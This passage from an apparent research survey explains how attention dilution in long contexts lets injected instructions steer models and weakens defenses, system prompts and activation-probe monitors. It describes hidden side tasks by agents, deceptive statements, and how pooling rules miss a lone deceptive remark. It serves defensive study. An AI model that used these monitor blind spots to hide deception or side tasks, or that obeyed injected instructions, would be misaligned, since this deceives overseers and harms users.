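Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, traced the ability to retrieve a planted sentence to a small set of attention heads, which they call retrieval heads. They counted a head as copying a token if, as the model wrote that token, the head gave its largest attention weight to the same token in the planted sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the planted sentence's tokens that it copies.

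The researchers ran about 600 tests per model, on texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only 3% to 6% of the heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero. In one version of Llama 2, 12 heads were active in every test. Models trained further for longer texts or for chat mostly used the same heads as the original model.

Switching off retrieval heads showed that models depend on them. Every model scored below 50% on the planted-fact test without its top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, while switching off 50 random heads had a much smaller effect. Models recalled part of the sentence when only the strongest heads were off, but gave fluent, invented answers when more were off. When models invented answers, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, as expected if the attention sink takes over when a head finds nothing to copy. Step-by-step reasoning also got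 worse without these heads, because the model has to keep referring back to the question. These models are old, but *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the same copying test to identify retrieval heads.

A retrieval head works more like a maximum than a mean. The definition requires only that the copied token get the largest weight, which could be well under half. But large weights are possible even in long texts. By the share formula, a token that scores 12 higher than each of 100,000 others gets 62% of the attention.

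The planted fact also doesn't have to survive many rounds of mixing. The skip connections preserve it at its own position, and a single head can carry it from there to the last token, repeating this for each token of the answer. The head can find the fact because the question at the end of the text produces a query that matches it.

### Repeating a fact and reasoning from it

Several models now have close to perfect exact recall. In the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), a model that uses full attention sparingly found planted facts almost perfectly at every depth, with a slight dip at 128,000 tokens. In the *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026), the best of four model versions recalled 98.1% of facts on average and 94.0% at the longest length. The other three recalled 88% to 91% at their longest lengths. According to the card, artificial tests like this can be a poor guide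 to practical work as texts get longer.

As the previous section described, questions that require an inference are harder, especially when the relevant facts are in the middle of a text. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) cites experiments in which models reasoned worse as the input grew, even though they could access all the relevant information.

The share formula suggests one reason. Suppose a question asks who can't eat at the office party. One sentence in a long text mentions that Dana is allergic to nuts, and another that the only dish contains almonds. The model needs both sentences, but neither resembles the question much, so both may have small score gaps. Finding a passphrase takes only one match, and the question repeats the words around it.

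### Instructions that nobody asked for

No question directs the model to an injected instruction, but language models are trained to notice and follow instructions. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models obey such instructions in texts of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The models had to review a research paper, screen a resume, review a code change or summarize an email thread. Each task had 100 synthetic documents and a set of real ones. An attack succeeded if the model gave the paper one of the top two ratings, called the candidate qualified, approved the code, or put the attacker's link in its summary.

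The main experiments tested six hand-written attacks on eight models. On two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest of these attacks succeeded in 61% and 98% of cases, averaged over the four tasks. Without an attack, the same outcomes occurred in 8% and 10% of cases, because models sometimes approve code or praise a paper anyway.

An instruction that makes up less than 2% of a document can therefore determine what the model does with the rest, but its success depends heavily on its wording. With GPT-4.1, the simplest attack never got its link into an email summary, while the strongest succeeded 68% of the time. In code review, the approval rate was 27% without an attack, 30% with the simplest attack and 86% with the strongest. The strongest attack is also much longer, with about 130 words for paper review compared with 11 for the simplest, so some of its advantage may come from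 having more tokens to attract attention.

The instruction's position clearly mattered only in code review, where the attack succeeded in 53% of cases when the instruction was in the first line, 85% when it was in the middle and 87% when it was in the last line. For email summaries, the rates were 62%, 71% and 70%, but with 100 documents per task the sampling error can be almost 10 points. For papers and resumes, the attack succeeded at least 92% of the time in every position.

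The code-review results don't fit repeated averaging under a causal mask, which would favor the front of the text because tokens there have the most paths to the end. They also don't fit the "lost in the middle" effect, which would produce a dip in the middle. Liu and colleagues suggest that the user's instruction, which comes first, is less likely to override an injected one that comes late.

Whether an injected instruction works can depend more on the task than on the text's length. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a standard attack on texts of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. Against GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 0% of cases when the model summarized government reports, 1% when it answered questions about several documents, 13% when it answered questions about research papers, and 68% when it completed code. Against the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the rates ranged from 27%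 to 97%.

### How protection weakens in long texts

To isolate the effect of length, Liu and colleagues kept the paper, attack and model the same and varied only how much of the paper they gave the model. They compared several defenses. PromptLocate is designed to find and remove injected passages before the text reaches the model. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text.

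| Text the model saw | No defense | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

Without a defense, the attack succeeded almost every time at any length. With a defense, it succeeded more often as the text grew longer. Attacks on MetaSecAlign 8B succeeded at most 1% of the time on three older benchmarks with short texts, but here the rate rose from 0% to 78%. The figures for the full paper are the same as the averages over all four tasks in the main results, which list 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for MetaSecAlign 8B on paper review alone, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. It is large with either set of figures. Liu and colleagues also caution that a larger version of MetaSecAlign may do better.

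They offer two possible causes but say their data can't distinguish between them. The added text may dilute the signal that the defense relies on, or it may change the positions of the trusted and injected instructions, and so their relative influence. MetaSecAlign 8B, for example, takes the trusted instruction and the untrusted text in separately marked parts of the input. If it relies on the few tokens that mark where the untrusted part begins, those tokens are a minority signal that a longer document could weaken.

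A second benchmark gives some evidence about position. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) expanded the short passages accompanying 694 questions to about 4,000 words each, keeping to the same topic. The table lists the average success rate of five types of attack on Llama-3.1-70B.

| Protection | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Brief warning before the text | 43.1% | 81.4% |
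| General warning about malicious content | 51.1% | 80.4% |
| User's task repeated after the text | 29.4% | 25.5% |

Length again had little effect on undefended models. On the two other models that Phan and colleagues tested, the success rate went from 87.2% to 87.4% and from 76.5% to 73.5%. The warnings stopped working in long texts, but repeating the task worked slightly better.

Within a single layer, dilution weakens a sentence equally wherever it stands, so dilution alone would have weakened the repeated task too. The repeated task probably worked better partly because it comes right before the model starts its answer. But its content also differs from a warning's, so a fair test would put the same sentence in both places. Repeating the task isn't reliable protection either. On the synthetic documents in *LongPIBench*, the strongest hand-written attack still succeeded at least 92% of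 the time against it.

Phan and colleagues propose a defense that filters passages before the model reads them, keeping only those that resemble the user's question and one another. On the long texts, this reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-70B to 0.4%, although an attacker who knew how the filter worked succeeded 23% of the time. Such a filter removes an injected instruction because it differs from the surrounding text, so it would probably also remove an unrelated remark that a monitor needed to see.

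### Attention moves to the injected instruction

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured attention inside a model during prompt injection attacks. Normally, certain heads direct much of the last token's attention to the user's instruction. When the data contained an injected instruction, attention in these heads shifted to it, and the shift was larger for attacks that succeeded more often. This is a correlation, and attention weights alone don't determine what a head passes on, but we would expect this pattern if the two instructions compete for the same heads.

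Hung and colleagues built a detector based on this shift. They compared 30 harmless sentences with attacked versions of the same sentences and chose the heads whose average attention to the user's instruction differed between the two sets by more than four times the sum of the sets' standard deviations. The detector averages this attention across the chosen heads and raises an alarm if the result is below a threshold. It worked well on short texts, in models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

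The detector raises many false alarms on long texts. Geng and colleagues found that it flagged every clean text in all six of their datasets. In *LongPIBench*, it flagged 23% to 43% of the clean synthetic documents and missed up to 21% of the attacked ones.

The share formula explains why this can happen. Suppose the user's instruction has 20 tokens that each score 5 above ordinary tokens, and the data consists of 100 ordinary tokens. The instruction then gets 97% of the attention. If an equally strong injected instruction replaces 20 of the ordinary tokens, the user's instruction gets only 49%, so a threshold of 70% separates the two cases. But with 10,000 ordinary tokens and no attack, the user's instruction gets only 23%, and the detector can't distinguish this dilution from an attack.

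The detector has a second problem with the long inputs that AI agents read. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, calculated how often it rates a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The average over five models was 97% on short texts but 57% on agent inputs that included long tool outputs. In the model they examined most closely, attention to the user's instruction *increased* in about 42% of the heads during an attack on these agent inputs, and the detector ignores such heads.

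A classifier trained on all heads using agent inputs of this kind reached 94%, so attention still contained a usable trace of the attack. But the same type of classifier reached at most 65% on these inputs when its training examples came from elsewhere. The agent dataset had only 51 examples, so all of its figures are rough.

*PISanitizer* uses attention to find injected tokens and remove them. A helper model receives the text with a request to follow any instructions in it. The model writes a single token, and the method measures that token's attention to each token of the text. It averages these weights over the heads in each layer and then takes the maximum over layers, since averaging over all layers would dilute a signal that is strong in only a few. If a group of neighboring tokens stands out enough, the method deletes the group and repeats the search.

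This removed 90% of the injected tokens on average, and clean texts lost less than one token each. In the main tests, attacks then succeeded at most 4% of the time. Replacing the maximum over layers with a plain average left the attack success rate at 1%, but the method deleted more useful text, and the model's score on its actual task fell from 0.59 to 0.55.

The request to the helper model also lowered the success rate of one type of attack, from 10% to between 3% and 4%. Asking for instructions makes them stand out, much as the final question makes a planted fact stand out.

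### System instructions that lose force

Often the instruction that might get lost is one the user or developer wants the model to keep following. A system prompt, where a developer sets a model's role and rules, comes at the start of a conversation. Under the causal mask, later text can't change its vectors, so its tokens resemble the group member whose opinion never changes. With endless averaging, everyone else would eventually adopt that member's opinion. But in a real model with a few dozen layers, the system prompt tends to lose influence as the conversation grows.

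*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) measured how much attention a chat model gives to its system prompt. Attention stayed nearly constant while the model wrote one reply, then dropped from one turn to the next. If the model averaged evenly over all tokens, attention to the prompt would fall smoothly with every new token. The model also followed its instructions less well as attention dropped, but the measurement doesn't prove that one caused the other. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), models can drift significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Newer work also finds that compliance falls with length across several types of model.

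The fading is also visible in the token vectors. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave a model two different prompts followed by the same text and measured how far apart the token vectors remained. After t tokens, the difference had shrunk roughly like

$$t^{-\alpha},$$

with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models, leaving aside the first layers. For α = 0.6, going from 16 to 1,024 tokens shrinks the difference about 12-fold. If the prompt's influence simply followed its share under even attention, α would be 1 and the difference would shrink 64-fold.

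The prompt's influence faded more slowly in untrained models, with α between 0.2 and 0.5. In these models, later tokens pick up information from the prompt and pass it to still later ones, the kind of spreading that repeated averaging produces. Training suppresses this effect. Xiang also proves that the prompt's influence eventually vanishes if attention scores are bounded and the text that follows is fixed, but the bound is too loose to predict anything at the lengths he measured.

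These results are compatible with near-perfect recall of planted facts. Nothing in the text after the prompt required the model to attend to it, so the prompt faded from the vectors of later tokens. It was still present at its own position, where a retrieval head could have found it in response to a question. A rule such as "never reveal passwords" is at a disadvantage because usually nothing in the conversation refers to it until it applies.

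Xiang's experiments provide more direct evidence that attention matters. Increasing the attention a model gave to its instructions made it follow them better, but also made it repeat them in its answers. In conversations with several turns, a boost that grew with length helped no more than a constant boost of the same average size.

In long sessions, models can stop obeying prohibitions while still following requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had 12 models read a file of eight formatting rules early in a scripted debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of cases at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Of the three other models with detailed data, two showed the same pattern and the third, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules.

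Gamage attributes the decline to dilution, but the results only partly fit that explanation. All the rules came from the same file, so dilution should have weakened requirements as well as bans. This difference may arise because each answer with the incident number adds another copy of it to the conversation, whereas an answer without bullet points adds nothing as easy to copy.

Adding about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions also made models break more rules. In the two models where Gamage tested neutral descriptions of similar length, they produced at most 38% of this effect, so content mattered more than length. Repeating the rules early enough restored compliance. The study used formatting rules because software can check them exactly, and compliance with safety rules may decline at a different rate.

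Long tasks add difficulties that have little to do with attention. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came after a longer history, mainly because they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), each doubling of the number of steps multiplied an agent's odds of success by about 0.64. Padding the context left this factor almost unchanged, at 0.67. Compressing the context lowered it to 0.50, although dilution would predict an increase. The decline seems to come mostly from carrying out many steps that depend on each other, so an agent can fail at a long task even if its original instruction is still easy to retrieve.

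## Does a faint cue survive in what a monitor reads?

A monitor that reads a model's internal vectors usually does its own averaging. A probe scores each token's vector, and a pooling rule then combines thousands of scores into one. This second round of averaging, outside the model, can lose a signal that is still present in the model's vectors.

### Five pooling rules

The simplest probe gives token j the score sⱼ = u·xⱼ, where xⱼ is the token's vector at some layer and u is a learned direction. Training adjusts u until texts with the property of interest, such as deception, score higher than other texts. For a text of n tokens, five common pooling rules are

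$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean:}\quad & \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j\\
\text{last token:}\quad & s_n\\
\text{attention-weighted:}\quad & \frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot x_j}\,s_j}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot x_j}}\\
\text{maximum:}\quad & \max_j\, s_j\\
\text{rolling window:}\quad & \max_t\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t}s_j
\end{aligned}$$

Attention-weighted pooling works like an attention head whose query q is the same for every text. The rolling-window rule takes the mean over each window of k consecutive tokens and keeps the highest mean.

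In the 10,000-token transcript from the first section, the 20 tokens of a deceptive sentence score 5 and all others score 0. Here, one harmless token elsewhere scores 8 instead. The table compares this transcript with a version that lacks the deceptive sentence. The window is 10 tokens wide, and the attention probe gives the deceptive tokens a score gap of 5.

| Pooling rule | With the deceptive sentence | Without it |
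|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 |
| Attention-weighted | 1.15 | 0.001 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 |
| Rolling window | 5 | 0.8 |

The maximum is 8 for both transcripts because of the stray token. The rolling window cuts that token's score to a tenth and leaves the sentence's score unchanged. Attention-weighted pooling also separates the two transcripts, but like any attention head, it dilutes the signal as the text gets longer. At 100,000 tokens, its score for the transcript with the sentence would fall to 0.14.

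Windows also suppress noise. Suppose ordinary scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the 20 deceptive tokens score only 2 higher than they otherwise would. The maximum would probably miss them, since the highest of 10,000 ordinary scores is about 4 anyway. But the mean of a window that covers exactly these 20 tokens rises by 2√20, or 8.9, standard errors, and chance rarely takes any window much above 4.3. With a window of 10 or 40 tokens the rise is 6.3 standard errors, and with one of 1,000 tokens it is only 1.3. The best window is therefore about as long as the signal, which the people who build the monitor don't know in advance. (In practice neighboring scores are correlated, which makes a window's mean noisier than this.)

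Last-token pooling works only if the model has carried the signal to the final token. It may not always do so. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), each vector contains information about earlier tokens, but in compressed and filtered form, so pooling over the whole text can recover information that no single position keeps.

### Harmful requests in very long prompts

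The clearest evidence that pooling can lose a signal comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), in which Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes were trained on vectors from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study does not cover deception by the model.

The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on very long prompts made up mostly of code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The others included a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last of several code collections.

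| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

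As expected, the mean fails because many low-scoring tokens outweigh a few high-scoring ones. If a harmful request has 500 tokens that each score 5, its mean is 5. Adding 900,000 tokens of code that each score −1 lowers the mean to −0.997, almost the same as for the code alone.

An attention probe can avoid this only with large score gaps. To give those 500 tokens half the weight among 900,000 others, it needs a gap of ln 1,800, or about 7.5. In a short prompt with 500 harmless tokens it needs no gap, so training on short examples does little to produce one. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe on long prompts, it missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, which shows that the vectors already contained the signal. But this training cost 22 times as much, partly because the vectors of million-token prompts don't fit into the memory of the chips that train the probe.

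The probe with 20 heads adds up the highest score along each of 20 learned directions. It missed no long attack but flagged most of the harmless long prompts. Longer texts have higher maximum scores even when they are harmless. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the highest is typically about 3.2 among 1,000 tokens and 4.8 among 900,000, a rise of 1.6 per head or about 32 across 20 heads. This may explain why the same design with the default number of heads flagged only 7.76% of harmless long prompts, while missing 0.4% of the long attacks.

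Rolling means came close to the results of long training without requiring it. Kramár and colleagues used 10-token windows, with attention weights inside each window. They also had an AI system search about 2,500 probe designs, and both designs they kept relied on something like a maximum.

All the thresholds came from short prompts. For each probe, the researchers picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error on short attacks and short harmless prompts, counting a false alarm ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The failures on long prompts therefore have two possible causes. The pooled scores of harmful and harmless prompts may overlap, or both may have drifted away from a threshold that would have worked at the old length. A threshold that changes with length could correct the drift. It would probably not rescue the mean, because in the example above the harmful request moves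 the score by only 0.003, and two harmless collections of code surely differ by more than that. (Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes trigger too often on long prompts, but theirs flagged none of the harmless ones. Its problem was missed attacks.)

Language models that read the prompt as text can have the same difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks, a lower rate than for the short ones, but the smaller Flash Lite missed 11.37% of the short attacks and 55.41% of the long ones.

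The best method overall combined the rolling-means probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the 8% of prompts the probe was most uncertain about. Together they made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars are wide. The top few probe designs didn't differ significantly from each other.

A complete harmful request is a stronger signal than a passing hint of deception because it can span many tokens and it states what the user wants.

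### Signals that are spread out or come at the end

If the evidence is spread over a whole text, taking the maximum discards most of it. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to find conversations in which a model's answer could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They used invented conversations for training and mostly real ones for testing. The best pooling rules were attention weighting, the mean, and a rule that weights each token by its own score. The last token did poorly throughout. The maximum and the rolling window came close to the best rules on only one dataset, a medical one.

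Their explanation is that the stakes of a conversation often depend on its whole context, whereas a few specific words may have been enough in the medical dataset. This fits the calculation in the section on wise crowds, where the mean was far better at detecting a small rise in every score. The best probe still caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language model that read the text.

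The last token can also be the best place to look. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can detect when a described case breaks a written rule, such as a company keeping personal data for too long. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Pooling rule | AUROC |
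|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over the response | 0.932 |
| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

These scores are inflated because the researchers chose the best layer for each probe. With that choice, even a random direction scored 0.714, and in 9 of the 20 subject areas the mean over all tokens did no better than a random direction.

The last token did well partly because the description of the case came at the end. When the researchers reordered the text to end with the rule instead, the AUROC fell to 0.668. None of the texts was longer than 512 tokens. On another benchmark, where typical cases were too long for the probe to read in full, last-token pooling scored 0.46. When the researchers deleted the rule, the probes performed equally well, so they seem to have detected a general impression of wrongdoing.

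Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found both patterns in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. For high-stakes conversations, probes that used every token reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, while last-token probes reached 0.69. For sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim, last-token pooling scored highest, with 0.879 on a new subject, and the two mean-pooled probes scored lowest. The replies followed a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", so honest and sycophantic replies differed mainly in the final word. An attention-weighted probe did nearly as well as the last-token probe, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the word that mattered.

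The mean and the maximum can also perform almost equally well. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, compared them as detectors of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Their probe computes 256 learned features for each token, takes each feature's maximum across the tokens, and combines the 256 results. On short answers, which averaged 6 to 35 tokens, the maximum beat the mean in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by about two points of AUROC on average.

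On answers of about 740 tokens, the maximum led by 0.783 to 0.759 on one model and tied at 0.739 on the other. The definition of a hallucinated answer probably helps explain why the advantage wasn't bigger on such long answers. An answer counted as hallucinated only if at least 10% of the names and other entities checked in it were unsupported, so the errors weren't rare. Answers with one false name in 740 tokens would be a better test of minority signals.

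How well the maximum works also depends on what it pools. When Fujikawa and Sato applied it to the model's vectors before computing any features, it did worse than the mean in 9 of the 12 combinations. A high value in one raw component may not mean anything, whereas training can shape a feature so that a high value indicates an error.

Dilution also affects probe training. When a probe averages over tokens, a feature active on 1% of them gets only a small share of the training signal. Fujikawa and Sato prove that taking the maximum instead provides a training signal at least 100 times as strong if all features are this rare and the token with a feature's highest value also has the longest vector among the tokens where that feature is active. A mean-pooled probe may therefore be slow to learn a rare cue even if its training examples contain it.

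### Probes for deception

Work on deception probes often starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Bajwa and Poesio describe the paper's best probe as scoring each token with a linear classifier and averaging the scores.

Bajwa and Poesio reused the Apollo probe's training method. They paired two conversations in which the assistant states the same true fact in the same words, after a system prompt that calls the assistant either honest or deceptive. The probe reads only the vectors for those words, so it has to tell the conversations apart by differences in the vectors. In a test where the model plays characters with a reason to lie, the Apollo probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio's best probe reached 0.706 on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Sadhu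 and colleagues object that high scores for such probes have been published without basic comparisons to a classifier that sees only the words and to a random direction.

For this type of probe, the signal seems to be spread across several tokens of the response. On the two deception tests combined, Bajwa and Poesio's linear classifier scored 0.722 with the mean over tokens and 0.571 with the last token. But the evidence is weak, because the last token reached 0.696 when they used a simpler method to find the direction. Their training examples were also very short, with a median of six tokens for the probe to read, so averaging over them would dilute a signal very little.

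Probes trained on one kind of lie often fail on another. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on single tokens of responses from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, then applied them to vectors averaged over whole responses. On four types of lie that weren't in the training data, a linear classifier had a mean AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

A second comparison suggests that the mean was not the main cause of this failure. The researchers asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and had a probe read only the final token. A probe trained on that token in half of each test set averaged 0.93 on the other half, so the token contained the information. A probe trained on other data averaged only 0.41 on the same token. Avoiding the mean didn't help this second probe, so most of the failure came from a direction that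 didn't fit the new lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) likewise found that probes for different kinds of deception fell into five groups, each with its own pattern of scores.

Lies that a model tells without being instructed to are especially hard to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall scores of 0.94 and 0.98 for a lie detector on two Llama models, but more than 90% of the deceptive responses in the test came from models instructed to deceive. On the remaining deceptive responses, the detector scored between 0.53 and 0.72. These spontaneous lies were a small minority of the examples, so they had little effect on the overall scores, much as a rare token has little effect on a mean.

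### Asking the model before reading its vectors

Several recent probes add a question at the end of the conversation and read the vectors there, instead of pooling over the response. *Did you lie?* (2026) asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads only the token where the model answers yes or no. The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on lies and on honest answers) was 0.82 across the models tested. Two other wordings of the question gave 0.79.

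As in a planted-fact test, the question lets the model's attention heads bring information from anywhere in the conversation to the token that the probe reads. The model itself then does the pooling, across many heads and layers, with weights that depend on the content.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this method, *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. They then monitored AI agents working on computer tasks. Some agents also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task.

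After each step, the monitor inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and compared the probe's scores for the two. If the agent has worked on a side task, "No" is a lie, so a probe for false statements can detect a harmful action that involved no statement.

On the SHADE-Arena tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. On a second set of tasks, BashArena, the probe had 98.0% and the monitor 97.6%. The gap was wider at a false alarm rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor did.

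Pooling still made some difference after the question. On most of the larger models, all four probe designs scored within 0.05 of each other. But on Kimi K3, a large open model, the two designs that combine every token of the final question and answer both scored 0.98, while the two that read only the last token scored 0.89 and 0.94. The designs also differ in other ways, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole gap.

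The wording of the question mattered more in long runs. On the long BashArena runs, the probes raised too many false alarms with less specific questions, so the researchers switched to asking whether the agent had taken actions towards a hidden side task. A more specific question probably gives the attention heads a better target, but the people who run the monitor must guess what to look for.

### One deceptive sentence in a long honest transcript

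The agent runs in *Telling FIBS* come closest to the example of a single deceptive remark in hours of work. In each dishonest run, the agent works honestly until it begins the side task, and the monitor scores every step. But every step from the start of the side task onward counts as a positive example. A step late in the side task comes after many other incriminating steps, so the results don't show how often the probe would catch a single incriminating step.

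False alarms also accumulate over a run. At a rate of 1% per step, 63% of honest runs with 100 steps would trigger at least one if the alarms were independent. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

A literature search found no test of a single deceptive sentence in a long honest transcript, though one may exist. None of the deception studies in this section measures how a probe's score changes with the length of the response. The closest is a small experiment in *Rift* (2026), which used 20 facts about geography and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It measured roughly how many directions the model's vectors varied in, which was higher for lies (0.238) than for honest answers (0.160). Because the prompts for lies were longer, the experiment padded the honest prompts to the same length. This raised the honest value to 0.179, about a quarter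 of the way to the value for lies, and the measure still separated all 20 pairs. But the padding lengthened only the prompt, so the experiment didn't test a lie that was a small part of a longer response.

The Gemini results suggest that in such a test, a plain mean would very likely miss the sentence, a maximum would catch it along with many harmless ones, and a rolling window would have the best chance. This assumes that the sentence's own tokens get high scores, which is doubtful for many hints of deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which evaluates eight earlier probes, notes that some so-called deception probes are really trained to detect lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude statements that are misleading but true.

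The first section's remark that the final report need not mention a failed test isn't a false statement, so even a perfect lie detector could give every token in the remark a low score. No pooling rule would then help. If the model were asked at the end, for example, whether the report leaves out any test results, it might answer with a false "No" that the probe could detect. That would work only if someone thought to ask about missing results and the model still connected the question to one remark made hours earlier.
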